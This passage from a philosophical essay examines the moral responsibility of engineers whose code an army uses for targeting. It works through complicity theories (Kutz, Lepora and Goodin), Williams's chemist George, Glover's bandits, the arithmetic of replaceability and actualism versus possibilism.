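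It is easier to tell when someone has breached a duty to refuse than a duty to help. The missile engineer breaches her duty to refuse whenever she works on the design, and she can meet it completely by stopping. A duty to help is vaguer. The developer could help this year or next, full-time or at weekends, by writing code or by training those who write it, and she may owe less if enough other people come forward. She can put it off for years without clearly doing wrong on any particular day. In Mill's terms, it is hard to say when others could start to exact this duty from her, except in an emergency like the invasion.

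People can fail in a duty without weakness of will, by acting consistently on a mistaken view of it. An engineer convinced by Forge may turn down air-defence work, lose money and never regret it. If she was one of the few who could have protected the city, she has failed in her duty. If Forge is right, the same is true of an engineer who designs missiles out of sincere patriotism. More courage or a stronger code of conduct would not help either of them unless they first changed their minds about what they owe.

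## Responsibility when a technology has civilian and military uses

The crop-survey engineer did not set out to design a weapon, so Forge's argument about people who design things to kill does not cover her original code. But an army now uses a version of that code to choose targets. If the army wrongly kills people, she may share some of the blame. Philosophers call this complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits.

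She can be complicit only if some of the strikes are wrong. If so, how responsible she is for those strikes depends on what she could foresee, what she intended, how much she contributed and how close her work was to the harm.

### Wiener's refusal to share missile work

Soon after the Second World War, a research scientist at a large aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a paper that Wiener had written during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, a US government body. The scientist wanted it for a guided missile project. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*.

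Scholars had customarily given scientific information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener thought that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing it was "not a necessarily innocent act". He wrote that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He did not want to take part in that, so he had to be careful about whom he told. His claim about missiles was too strong, since an army can also use them to shoot down bombers, but his reasoning would apply to any weapon he had good reason to fear.

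Wiener knew that his refusal would not stop the project. The paper belonged to the government and was merely out of print, so the company could get it with enough effort. He called his refusal a "pro forma" protest and was glad of the chance to raise the moral issue. He also said he did not expect to publish any future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could make their own decisions if they received similar requests, but he did not propose a boycott.

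In *Pure Science*, an article in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and thought that his critics had lower moral standards but better logic. Nobody can publish a result for everyone except the military. Turning away one missile engineer achieves almost nothing if the paper is in the libraries, and withholding it altogether also keeps it from doctors and telephone engineers. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* describes a similar dilemma among some of the Manhattan Project's physicists, who hoped that their knowledge might deter war and feared that someone would misuse it.

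Wiener soon gave up on suppression. In a passage of *Cybernetics* (1948), reprinted online as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that suppressing the new technology would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. He recommended explaining it to the public and working in fields far from war, such as physiology. He had moved from trying to control what others did with his results to choosing his own future work, which he could control.

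Wiener's case was easier than most in one respect, because he knew who was asking and what the project was for. Someone who writes software for crop insurers doesn't get a request that identifies a military user and purpose.

### Foreseeing harm and intending it

Many people who supply dual-use technology foresee that it may do harm without wanting it to. Under the doctrine of double effect, this difference can matter. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, explains that under this doctrine an act with a foreseen bad effect may be permissible on four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must outweigh the bad. A driver who swerves to avoid a crowd and hits a pedestrian may meet all four, because the swerve saves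 the crowd, not the pedestrian's death.

Selling crop software could pass this test even if the seller suspects that some army will eventually misuse it, because farmers get better surveys whether or not anyone is bombed. Tuning the software to find people for an army to attack is much harder to defend under this test. The engineer may not want anyone to die, but her work is useful to the army only because it helps to attack people.

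Scientists who intend no harm still need to look for ways their work could cause it. In 2005, the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, issued biosecurity principles that academies in more than 60 countries endorsed. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reprints the principles, which call on scientists to consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their work and state that a good conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse.

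Blomberg argues that another person's free choice does not by itself lessen responsibility. On this view, an engineer is no less responsible for a death merely because an army officer freely decided to use her code. In one version of Blomberg's example, a man called Stringer shoots his victim. In the other, Stringer says things to a man called Omar to get him to shoot the victim. Omar is to blame in the second version, but Stringer is no less to blame than if he had fired the shot himself. Most people seem to give more weight to how close a person is to the harm. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* describes experiments in which participants blamed the person who carried out a crime more than the person who solicited it, although criminal law does not treat the one who carries it out as inherently more culpable.

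Blomberg's argument is convincing about Stringer, who wants his victim dead and arranges the death. It shows less about a supplier who has no such aim. But it does show that "somebody else decided" is not a complete defence for her, because she still has to say what she expected that person to decide.

### Taking part in what a group does

Thousands of people contribute to modern weapons, and most of them could say that the army would have done the same without them. The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that this does not excuse them. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference to the firestorm. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), he argues that all the crews were implicated in the firestorm because each intended to take part in the raid.

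Kutz's Complicity Principle, as Pauer-Studer quotes it in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, holds that a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally participates in their wrong, "independently of the actual difference I make". Many people find it natural to think that we answer only for harms that depended on us, and only for events we control, and the principle conflicts with both ideas. Kutz argues that people who act together see the result as something *we* did. If one friend buys the wine and another the cheese, both can say they put on a picnic, and the same applies when the joint result is terrible.

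Two of Kutz's cases are close to the engineer's. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they are used in making landmines as well as in consumer products. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit if he keeps working with the company, even if he doubts its aims. In the other, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory that the US Defense Department funds to develop a technology with likely uses in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her research makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she cannot sincerely leave that project out when she describes what she is doing.

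Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology here, because some people deceive themselves so well that they easily see their work as harmless. She proposes asking whether a person's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the organisation she works for. Under this test Miriam's sincerity doesn't matter. That seems an improvement, since otherwise people could avoid complicity by not thinking about what their work contributes to.

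In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith objects that Kutz's principle spreads accountability too widely. She imagines Manu, who knows that his workmates want to play rugby in a park. To clear space for the game, he shouts at some picnickers, kicks their plates and spits in their salad. He has taken part in his workmates' project, so on her reading of Kutz they are accountable for the spitting, even though they knew nothing about it.

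The word "intentionally" is also a problem. The landmine engineer may intend only to make good modules and get paid, and it is a stretch to say that he intends to take part in making mines. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, avoids this by counting everyone who *knowingly* takes part. That fits the landmine case better, but it also includes the company's accountant and any cleaner who has learned from the newspapers what the factory makes. They may all be complicit, but hardly to the same extent, so an account of complicity must also allow for degrees.

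### Grading complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to grade it. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, say that the blame for an act of complicity depends on four things:

- how bad the main wrong is
- how responsible the person is for contributing to it
- how much she contributed
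- how far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes

They write this as a function of four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to the book, sets out the full equation:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility appears in both terms, so if it is zero there is no blame. To be responsible, a person must have acted voluntarily, and she must either have known or have been in a position where she could and should have known, both that she was contributing and that what she was contributing to was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame. A person can still be to blame when shared purpose is zero, since Lepora and Goodin hold that knowing contribution is enough.

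According to Lawford-Smith, a person's contribution to a wrong combines six elements, which Lepora and Goodin suggest combining into a weighted average from 0 to 100. The elements are how essential her act was, how close it was to the wrong, whether she could undo it, whether she did it once or repeatedly, what part she had in the planning, and whether she and the wrongdoer respond to each other's actions.

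Badness describes the wrong, not the character of the person who commits it, so an accomplice can be more to blame than the main wrongdoer. In one of the book's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim does. Killing the woman is a worse wrong than inducing someone to kill her, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress and Sam does not. By the same reasoning, a well-paid engineer could be more to blame for an unlawful strike than a conscript who launches it for fear of prison.

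Oddly, the badness of the wrong does not affect the equation's second term, so approving of a petty theft seems to add as much blame as approving of a massacre. Lepora and Goodin could avoid this by scoring a purpose partly on how bad it is. Lawford-Smith admits that the framework is also laborious to apply, and notes that it gives no guidance on what a complicit person ought to do next. Still, it separates facts that people often confuse, such as how much somebody did and how much she knew.

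### The engineer at three stages

Before the sale, the crop-survey engineer has written most of the detection code for farmers and insurers. Her contribution to the later strikes is already large, because the contractor's version depends on that code. But on Kutz's account she has not taken part in any killing, because the only joint project she has joined is surveying crops. On Lepora and Goodin's account, she bears no blame unless she could and should have known that an army would get the software. For them, what she should have known depends on how much time and effort she ought to have spent finding out. She could have asked the sales staff whether they were talking to military customers, and if there were rumours, she probably should have. Nobody could reasonably expect her to trace every possible buyer.

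Learning of the sale cannot make the engineer blameworthy for code she innocently wrote years ago, but what she does next matters. If she keeps fixing bugs in a program that goes to both insurers and the contractor, she is in the same position as Kutz's landmine engineer. Her contribution is small, but she makes it knowingly, and Lawson would certainly call her complicit. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply Lepora and Goodin's framework to fertility clinics that push unproven treatments. They argue that a complicit person has a duty to respond, for example by challenging the practice, reducing her part in it, or at least acknowledging that part and raising her concerns. The engineer could ask her company to end the licence or to stop sending the contractor her updates. Whether she is to blame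 overall depends partly on whether she takes steps like these.

When her manager asks her to tune the software for targeting, she can no longer point to its civilian uses in her defence. She would be improving a part built for a weapon system, which is weapons work by any definition. The change would be specific to the army's needs and contribute directly to the strikes, and she would know what it was for. Miriam's defence would be even less believable from her, since nobody could describe the task without mentioning the army's purpose.

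The equation can be applied to these stages using invented scores from 0 to 1, with the badness of the wrongful strikes set at 1. If she could not have known about the sale, her responsibility for the original code is 0, and so is her blame. If she ignored obvious signs, her responsibility might be 0.3, and with a contribution of 0.3 her blame is 0.09. If she fixes bugs after finding out, her responsibility might be 0.9 and her contribution 0.1, so her blame is again 0.09. If tuning the code for targeting raises her contribution to 0.5, her blame is 0.45, assuming she does not share the army's purpose. If fear of dismissal halves her responsibility, it also halves her blame.

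Nobody can measure these quantities, and other people would choose different numbers. But the calculation shows that carelessness about a large contribution can be as bad as knowingly making a small one. It measures only what Lepora and Goodin call *pro tanto* blame, meaning blame as far as the complicity goes. There may also be good reasons to contribute, such as preventing something worse.

It is harder to settle whether she might be more than complicit. Someone who shares in planning and carrying out a wrong is a co-principal, one of the people who commit it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* includes in this group consultants who customise a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. Tuning the detection of small moving objects looks similar. But Lepora and Goodin describe collaborators as people who accept a plan and act on it without making it their own,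 which seems a better description of an engineer who dislikes the job and does it anyway. If she worked out with the army's officers whom the software should look for, she would be a co-principal.

### How engineers and firms draw the line

Engineers tend to define their own responsibility narrowly. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often did not think they had the responsibility or the power to address the questions in responsible AI guidelines. Many assumed that this work belonged to people earlier or later in the supply chain.

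In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from standard components that people can use without understanding how they work. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also splits up the knowledge people need to feel responsible, because the person who trains a model doesn't know where others will use it and the person who installs it doesn't know what went into it. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists four common barriers to responsible practice: modularity and the metaphor of a supply chain; perceived neutrality; lack of power to act; and organisational culture.

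Widder and Nafus's interviews are evidence of how engineers think, not of who is responsible. Modularity reduces an engineer's responsibility if it keeps her from finding out about a harm, but if she could find out by emailing the next person in the chain, it only makes her less inclined to ask. The interviews were also about AI work generally, and people may feel differently about a customer who wants to choose targets.

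Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), in *Abstracted Away*, suggest that researchers learn this distance early. The three graduate students recorded 16 hours of discussion about their own experiences. They argue that beginners in programming learn to use a function without looking inside it, and that computing research applies the same habit to people. In one of their examples, a data science assignment on insurance risk required students to delete unusual medical records, included a discussion question about the people behind those records, and then continued as before. They use the term "affect abstraction" for distancing oneself emotionally from one's work in order to tolerate the harm it does. The experiences of three people who already felt like outsiders cannot show how common this is, but an engineer who feels nothing about a targeting task may have had some training in this detachment.

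Companies may be less troubled by military work than their engineers are. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI firms and found that the industry regards the US Department of Defense as an attractive customer. Contract law and slow procurement were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Engineers at these firms may not share the decision-makers' views.

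A firm can distinguish between a general product that armies may also buy and a tool made for combat. This distinction roughly matches the difference between the engineer's second and third stages, and it matters morally because a combat tool has no other purpose that could explain the work. But software can change gradually from one into the other. A farmer might want to track stray cattle at dusk, and a feature that finds cattle will also find people. If a manager schedules that feature for the crop product the month after the contractor asks for it, the engineer has good reason to wonder whether the request came from farmers or the contractor.

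### Agreeing not to know

A supplier can avoid learning how a customer uses its technology. It may accept secrecy, under which the army tells it nothing about operations, or sign "any lawful use" terms, which let a government use the technology for any legal purpose. Since blame depends on knowledge, not knowing could look like a way to escape blame.

Stanbury and colleagues distinguish wilful ignorance, in which a person could and arguably should have known, from non-wilful ignorance, in which others withhold the information. Ignorance caused by military secrecy looks non-wilful, because the supplier cannot find out about a particular strike. But before signing, the supplier could have found out what the terms allowed, and it could have asked for reports, excluded some uses or declined. It is to blame for what it did when it signed, just as the student who could not hand in his paper by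 8:57 is to blame for going to the cinema the evening before.

A firm that gives a defence ministry its detection software for any lawful use knows that the permitted uses include targeting people, even though it does not know whom the army will target. On Pauer-Studer's test, it could not coherently go on describing itself as a maker of crop software with no part in the killing. Such terms can also increase the firm's contribution, because giving up the right to object makes its help harder to undo.

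There are respectable reasons for such terms. An army cannot discuss operations with every company whose software it uses, and a leak could get soldiers killed. Someone might add that in a democracy, elected governments and courts should decide what the military may do, not software executives, who have no special wisdom about it. These arguments are good when the supplier has grounds to trust the army and the institutions that supervise it. They are much weaker if there are credible reports of unlawful strikes, or if the government's own lawyers make the final decision on what is lawful. The law also permits some things that are wrong, so the supplier still bears part of the moral risk even if the army promises to obey the law.

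Choosing not to know how a technology will be used does not reduce a supplier's responsibility by much, and it can leave the supplier more to blame than one that insisted on being told and was deceived. It is probably still not as bad as continuing to supply an army after learning about a particular massacre, because the supplier has accepted the risk of such a wrong rather than one it knows about.

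The people who agree to such terms are usually not the people who write the code. If the crop-survey engineer's directors sign an "any lawful use" contract and tell her nothing, her ignorance is not wilful, but it becomes wilful if she deliberately avoids asking. She is in a different position if she applies to work on a secret project knowing that nobody will ever tell her what it is for. Wartime agencies had restricted discussion even among scientists working on the same project, and in 1947 Wiener worried that continuing this in peacetime would lead to the "total irresponsibility of the scientist".

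## The argument that someone else will do the work

An engineer may admit that she would be complicit in unjust killing and still see no point in refusing, because her employer would give the job to someone else. She is replaceable to the extent that someone else would do the same work if she refused. Some students gave this reason in a 2026 survey, and politicians use it too. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) cites Boris Johnson, Britain's foreign secretary in 2016. When members of parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia that year, he told them that other Western countries would quickly take over the sales and care less about humanitarian law. Companies can be as replaceable as engineers. Several signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2026, so it had other suppliers if one refused.

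### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case in which someone else will do the work. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to keep the family, and their small children are suffering as a result. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says that he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that he isn't keen on them either, but the laboratory will carry on without George, and the post will go to a rival who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster. The older man is alarmed by this rival, which is one reason he wants George to have the job.

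Utilitarians judge acts by their overall consequences. Williams thought they would find it obvious that George should accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong because it ignores George's integrity. He used "integrity" to mean acting from the convictions a person takes most seriously, rather than honesty.

Williams's argument starts from what he called negative responsibility, the utilitarian idea that people are as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, if George refuses and the rival makes deadlier weapons, George is responsible for the difference. His duty then depends on the rival's ambitions, and George's own opposition to chemical weapons counts only as one preference among many. Williams thought it absurd to expect someone to set aside a conviction he has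 built his life around because other people's plans have changed the utilitarian calculation.

Williams did not claim that integrity outweighs everything. In his other case, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to release nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but denied that this is obvious. He thought that in both cases people have to take seriously the difference between killing someone and acting in a way that leads someone else to kill.

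Integrity gives people a reason to refuse only if they have the relevant convictions, and George's rival would not betray any principle by taking the job. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) adds that convictions can rest on mistakes. He gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to fund Karl Marx's research. Most people would say Engels showed integrity by staying. So Williams's argument may explain why George should refuse, but it can't show that every chemist should. Anyone who thinks the rival also ought to refuse needs a different reason, such as the wrong of helping to make weapons that will kill people unjustly.

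### Keeping one's hands clean

A common reply to Williams is that George cares more about his own purity than about the people the weapons will kill. Williams discussed a version of this charge, that a refusal like Jim's is "self-indulgent squeamishness". He answered that people who make this charge treat the reluctance as just an unpleasant feeling, when the person who feels it sees it as a sign that the act is wrong. Calling someone squeamish does not settle whether the act is wrong.

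The philosopher Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), found this answer too generous to people who refuse. He pointed out that people can distrust one of their moral feelings without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by animal experiments may consider what the experiments contribute to medicine and decide that the revulsion was excessive. Glover also separated judging an act from judging the person who does it. If Jim says that he simply can't shoot anybody, he has an admirable trait that led him to a bad decision. He is much less admirable if he says that he has read an interesting article by Williams and must preserve his integrity even though nineteen lives will be lost. Glover compared this attitude to a story in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling an old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion when other sinners cling to her. She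 kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and the onion breaks.

The charge of self-indulgence is much weaker against George than against Jim. Jim can see the nineteen people who will live if he shoots, but George can only guess how much faster his rival would work and whether anyone would use the result. If the rival would do exactly as much damage as George, the victims lose nothing if George refuses. It is also odd to call a man self-indulgent for turning down a salary that his family badly needs.

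### Bandits and beans

Glover's essay begins with a scientist who agrees that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but adds, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover notes that hired killers and police torturers could say the same, since somebody will always take those jobs. Few people would accept the argument from them, but he thinks it is hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

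He first deals with a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 unarmed people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. The following week they have qualms about doing it again, until they notice that each plate holds 100 beans and that nobody can tell 100 beans from 99. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and they leave feeling that they have harmed no one.

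The villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Each bandit has eaten 100 beans, and together they have taken all 10,000. If a loss that nobody can notice counts as no harm, each bandit has done nothing wrong, yet 100 harmless acts have together emptied every plate. Glover concludes, in his principle of divisibility, that when harm is a matter of degree and 100 acts together cause a noticeable amount of it, each act causes a hundredth of that amount. Each bandit has therefore taken a hundredth of 100 lunches, or one lunch, the same as in the first raid.

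Derek Parfit later used a similar example about pain. As the New Statesman (2025) retells it, each of 1,000 torturers presses a button that turns up the current very slightly on all 1,000 victims. The victims end up in severe pain, although no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

The principle rebuts an engineer's claim that her share of a weapon is too small to count, but not the claim that someone else will do the work if she refuses. If one bandit stays at home, every villager keeps a bean. But if a hundred-and-first bandit is waiting to replace anyone who drops out, staying at home saves no beans. George is in a similar position.

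Glover also argues that asking "What if everyone did that?" does not answer this argument. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he says the answer depends on how "that" is described. The results would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but if every scientist who would otherwise be replaced by an equally good one did so, the results would be the same as if they had all refused. The full description includes the replacement, so the original problem remains.

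### The arithmetic of replacement

In MacAskill's version of the argument, the difference a person makes is the effect of their work minus the effect a replacement would have had. A charity worker who saves ten lives a week, and whose replacement would have saved nine, makes a difference of one life a week. The same calculation works for harm, and it can allow for the chance that nobody else would take the job.

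Suppose that the work will cause harm H if the engineer does it. If she refuses, her employer finds a replacement with probability r, and the replacement causes a fraction q of the harm that she would have caused. The expected harm after she refuses is r × q × H, so refusing prevents

H − rqH = H(1 − rq)

Suppose an engineer's work would cause 100 unjust deaths. If she refuses, there is a 90% chance of finding a replacement, who would be slightly less able and cause 95% as much harm. Refusing then prevents an expected 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or 14.5, deaths. She would be wrong to think that refusing prevents all 100 deaths or that it makes no difference.

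If the replacement is keener than she is, like George's rival, q is greater than 1. With q = 1.2 and r still 0.9, refusing raises the expected number of deaths from 100 to 108. Refusing increases the expected harm only when q is greater than 1/r. That means the replacement has to be over 11% more harmful than she is if her employer has a 0.9 chance of finding one, and over twice as harmful if the chance is 0.5.

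The answer is sensitive to guesses. If q stays at 1.2 but r falls from 0.9 to 0.7, refusing prevents 16 deaths instead of adding 8. Few engineers know their employer's chances of filling the post that accurately. George knows only because Williams stipulates it, and within the story he has to rely on an older chemist who wants him to accept. A manager who needs someone for a targeting project also has a motive to say that somebody else will do it anyway.

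### Delay, rare skills and other people's choices

The argument had influential supporters outside philosophy. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, used it in its early days to help defend taking potentially harmful jobs. In 2015 the organisation apologised, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, for having sometimes presented a "misleadingly simple view". It said that employers often can't find anyone suitable at the same salary, and that their first choice is often much better than the next candidate. In the formula, the first point lowers r and the second lowers q.

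Both points apply to the crop-survey engineer, who wrote most of the detection code. Her company could surely hire another programmer, so r is high. But a newcomer might take months to understand the code and never tune it as well. People with rare skills have the weakest grounds for saying that someone else would do the work, and employers also try hardest to keep them.

Refusing can also prevent deaths by delaying the software. If her refusal delays it by six months in a two-year war, a quarter of the strikes may take place without it. Assuming that the harm is spread evenly over the war, q falls from 0.95 to about 0.71, and refusing prevents nearly 36 deaths instead of 14.5. But if the army postpones its attacks until the software is ready, the delay prevents no deaths.

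Whoever takes the engineer's job also leaves or turns down another, which someone else may then fill. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, calls this the "Iteration Effect" and argues that comparing a person only with their immediate replacement leaves it out. Hiring a replacement from another weapons company may prevent some of the harm he would have done there, while hiring one from a firm that makes hospital scanners may leave patients worse off. The engineer's next job matters too. Glover notes that a scientist who turns down weapons research can look for more useful work, while the other applicants were probably not choosing on that basis.

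A scientist's choice to take or refuse weapons work may influence colleagues. In Glover's view, a respected scientist who takes a chemical weapons job makes such work slightly more respectable, and one who refuses on principle does the opposite. Refusing also leaves the scientist free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Effects like these can build on themselves, as when a currency loses value because people see others selling it. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports experiments on the excuse that someone else will do it anyway, with results consistent with a clear social norm limiting the excuse's influence. If refusals help to keep such a norm alive, they may make it less likely that someone else will do the work on the next project.

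The formula also treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, which is misleading when harm depends on several people acting together. Suppose that only twelve engineers in a country can build a guidance system and the project needs eight. If one refuses, the project continues and the formula gives zero. The same is true for each engineer who refuses, as long as no more than three others do. But if five refuse, the project stops. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem, in which enough people acting the same way produce a bad result although no individual seems to make a difference. If an engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance that exactly four others will refuse, she can expect her own refusal to prevent, on average, 10 deaths out of 100.

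The personal harm from refusing is missing as well. It may be reasonable to lose a job to prevent 14.5 deaths, but it is harder to ask George's family to bear hardship for no expected benefit. MacAskill grants that nobody is morally obliged to make too great a sacrifice. Accepting the job can also harm the person who takes it. Glover thinks a scientist who despises his own work may lose the self-respect he needs to behave well in the rest of his life. MacAskill mentions burnout and the risk of picking up colleagues' values.

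Williams was suspicious of appeals to side effects because he thought that people accept them on much weaker evidence when they support the conventional choice. George is not famous, so he probably won't influence anybody, and a utilitarian can't give much weight to his feeling that he has done wrong if, by utilitarian calculation, he has done right. Glover admits that side effects can fail to settle the matter, for example when a scientist has little influence, a large family and no other prospects. But for most engineers, replacement by someone keener isn't certain, and delay and the loss of a skilled worker are ordinary effects of refusing that can be large.

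### Difference and responsibility

The replacement argument can change which act is best. If George has good reason to believe that his rival would do far more damage, that would justify his taking the job, not just excuse it. MacAskill cites Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories badly for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler would have been less admirable if he had escaped and saved fewer people.

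MacAskill goes further and argues that people should often take controversial jobs, including, in his view, jobs in the arms industry, if the pay lets them give much more to charity. Part of his defence is that nobody need be worse off. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, so an oil engineer who emits no more than her replacement would have has not made anyone's life worse. But two engineers' targeting programs will make different mistakes, so even if the total number of wrongful deaths is the same, some people will die who would have lived if the other engineer had done the work. In such cases, MacAskill's defence requires the harm to be an unintended side effect of a much greater good, so it faces the same difficulty with targeting work as the doctrine of double effect.

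Even when the sums favour taking the job, the person who takes it may still be responsible for the results. 80,000 Hours points out that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. MacAskill himself does not defend working as a hitman or a concentration camp guard. If being replaceable removed responsibility, it would do so in those jobs too, because other people would apply for them. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide Enron's losses, said that the company "would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

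Being replaceable may still reduce a person's blame. Lepora and Goodin measure contribution partly by how essential an act was, so someone the employer could easily replace scores lower on that element. She scores no lower on how close her work was to the killing or how often she did it. Kutz would hold her accountable whether or not she could be replaced.

If the excuse removed responsibility, everyone could use it. Suppose ten engineers could each build a weapon alone, and each would do so if the others refused. Whoever builds it can truthfully say that nine others were ready to. If that removed her responsibility, nobody would be responsible for a weapon that existed only because somebody chose to build it, and people could escape responsibility by making sure they always had willing colleagues.

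Falk and colleagues tested a similar situation in the laboratory. People working alone chose between €10 and the life of a mouse, so anyone who refused the money saved a mouse. Others made the same choice at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. A larger share took the money in the groups, and the less likely people thought it was that their own choice would decide the outcome, the more likely they were to take it. They were mostly right about that likelihood. If half of all people would take the money, the probability that the other seven members all refuse is only 1 in 128. At least one member of every group took the money, so all the groups' mice died. Many of those who took it could say that refusing would have saved no mice, although the mice died only because people in the groups took the money.

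The experiment shows how relying on the excuse can help make it true, because each person who does so becomes one of the people others expect to act badly, though choosing between €10 and a mouse is very different from choosing a career. In a reply to MacAskill, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog makes the related point that in finance, shared responsibility for harm feels lighter, but the harm adds up. It quotes a Wall Street veteran's view that the mortgage securitisation industry could not undo the damage it did even by giving away all the money it had ever made.

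### Whether refusing is only a symbol

Someone who accepts all this may reply that it makes refusal merely symbolic. If the engineer is responsible for what she does whether or not it changes anything, then refusing keeps her out of the killing but does nothing for the people under the drones, because the killing goes on. Wiener seemed to accept this about his own "pro forma" protest.

The argument that someone else will do the work is right about some cases. When a replacement is certain and equally good, one engineer's refusal has almost no direct effect on the victims. But she may still have a reason to refuse. A man who declines to shoot someone whom a hitman is about to shoot is refraining from killing, and he would have the same reason to refrain if nobody ever heard about it.

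The reply also depends on the assumption that a symbolic act has no effects. Glover thought that refusing for the sake of clean hands was a mistake, but he remarked that the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's refusal to take part in official lies had influenced Russia enough to be worth the risk, even judged strictly by its consequences. He added that someone as well known as Bertrand Russell could make a great difference by refusing to join in a wrong, while most people attract far less attention. The crop-survey engineer is more like most people, so if her refusal has an effect beyond the project, it will probably be on the few colleagues her manager asks next.

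## Staying in the job to influence it, and doing the work carefully

The crop-survey engineer might take the targeting job because she hopes to make the software less harmful. Only someone on the team can argue against a feature before it ships. In Williams's story, George could have slowed the chemical weapons research without any courage, by being less keen than his rival. The engineer would need courage to oppose a feature that a paying customer has asked for, and she may know from experience that she usually gives in.

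### Professor Procrastinate

*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) describes a professor called Procrastinate whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, someone else will write a slightly worse one. If he accepts, he will keep putting it off, although nothing would stop him from writing it, and no review will appear, which is the worst outcome.

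Actualists think he ought to decline, because they count what he would in fact do after accepting. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because the best thing he could do is accept and then write the review. Both sides can agree that he is able to write it, since he would succeed if he tried and did not give up, which is Estlund's test for ability. They disagree about whether his predictable failure should affect what he ought to do now.

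People who believe in a duty to do defence work can face the same choice. A programmer may think she ought to join an air-defence team but know that she would get bored and leave within a month. An actualist would say she should let someone more likely to stay take the post.

For the crop-survey engineer, suppose that the contractor wants a feature that marks anyone running away from a strike as a target. These invented numbers count the unjust deaths:

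- If she turns the job down, a less able programmer builds the software with the feature, and 90 people die.
- If she takes the job and blocks the feature, 50 people die.
- If she takes the job and gives way, 100 people die, because her code works better than the other programmer's.

She thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of blocking the feature. A possibilist would tell her to take the job and block the feature, since 50 is the fewest deaths she could bring about. An actualist would point out that if she takes the job, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 100, or 95, which is worse than 90. She ought to turn it down.

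Strictly speaking, actualism concerns what a person *would* do, and philosophers usually write as if there were a definite fact about that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). The paper *Probabilism* develops a rival view for people whose future choices are still open. But weighting outcomes by their probability is in the spirit of actualism, and is how most people would think about a job offer.

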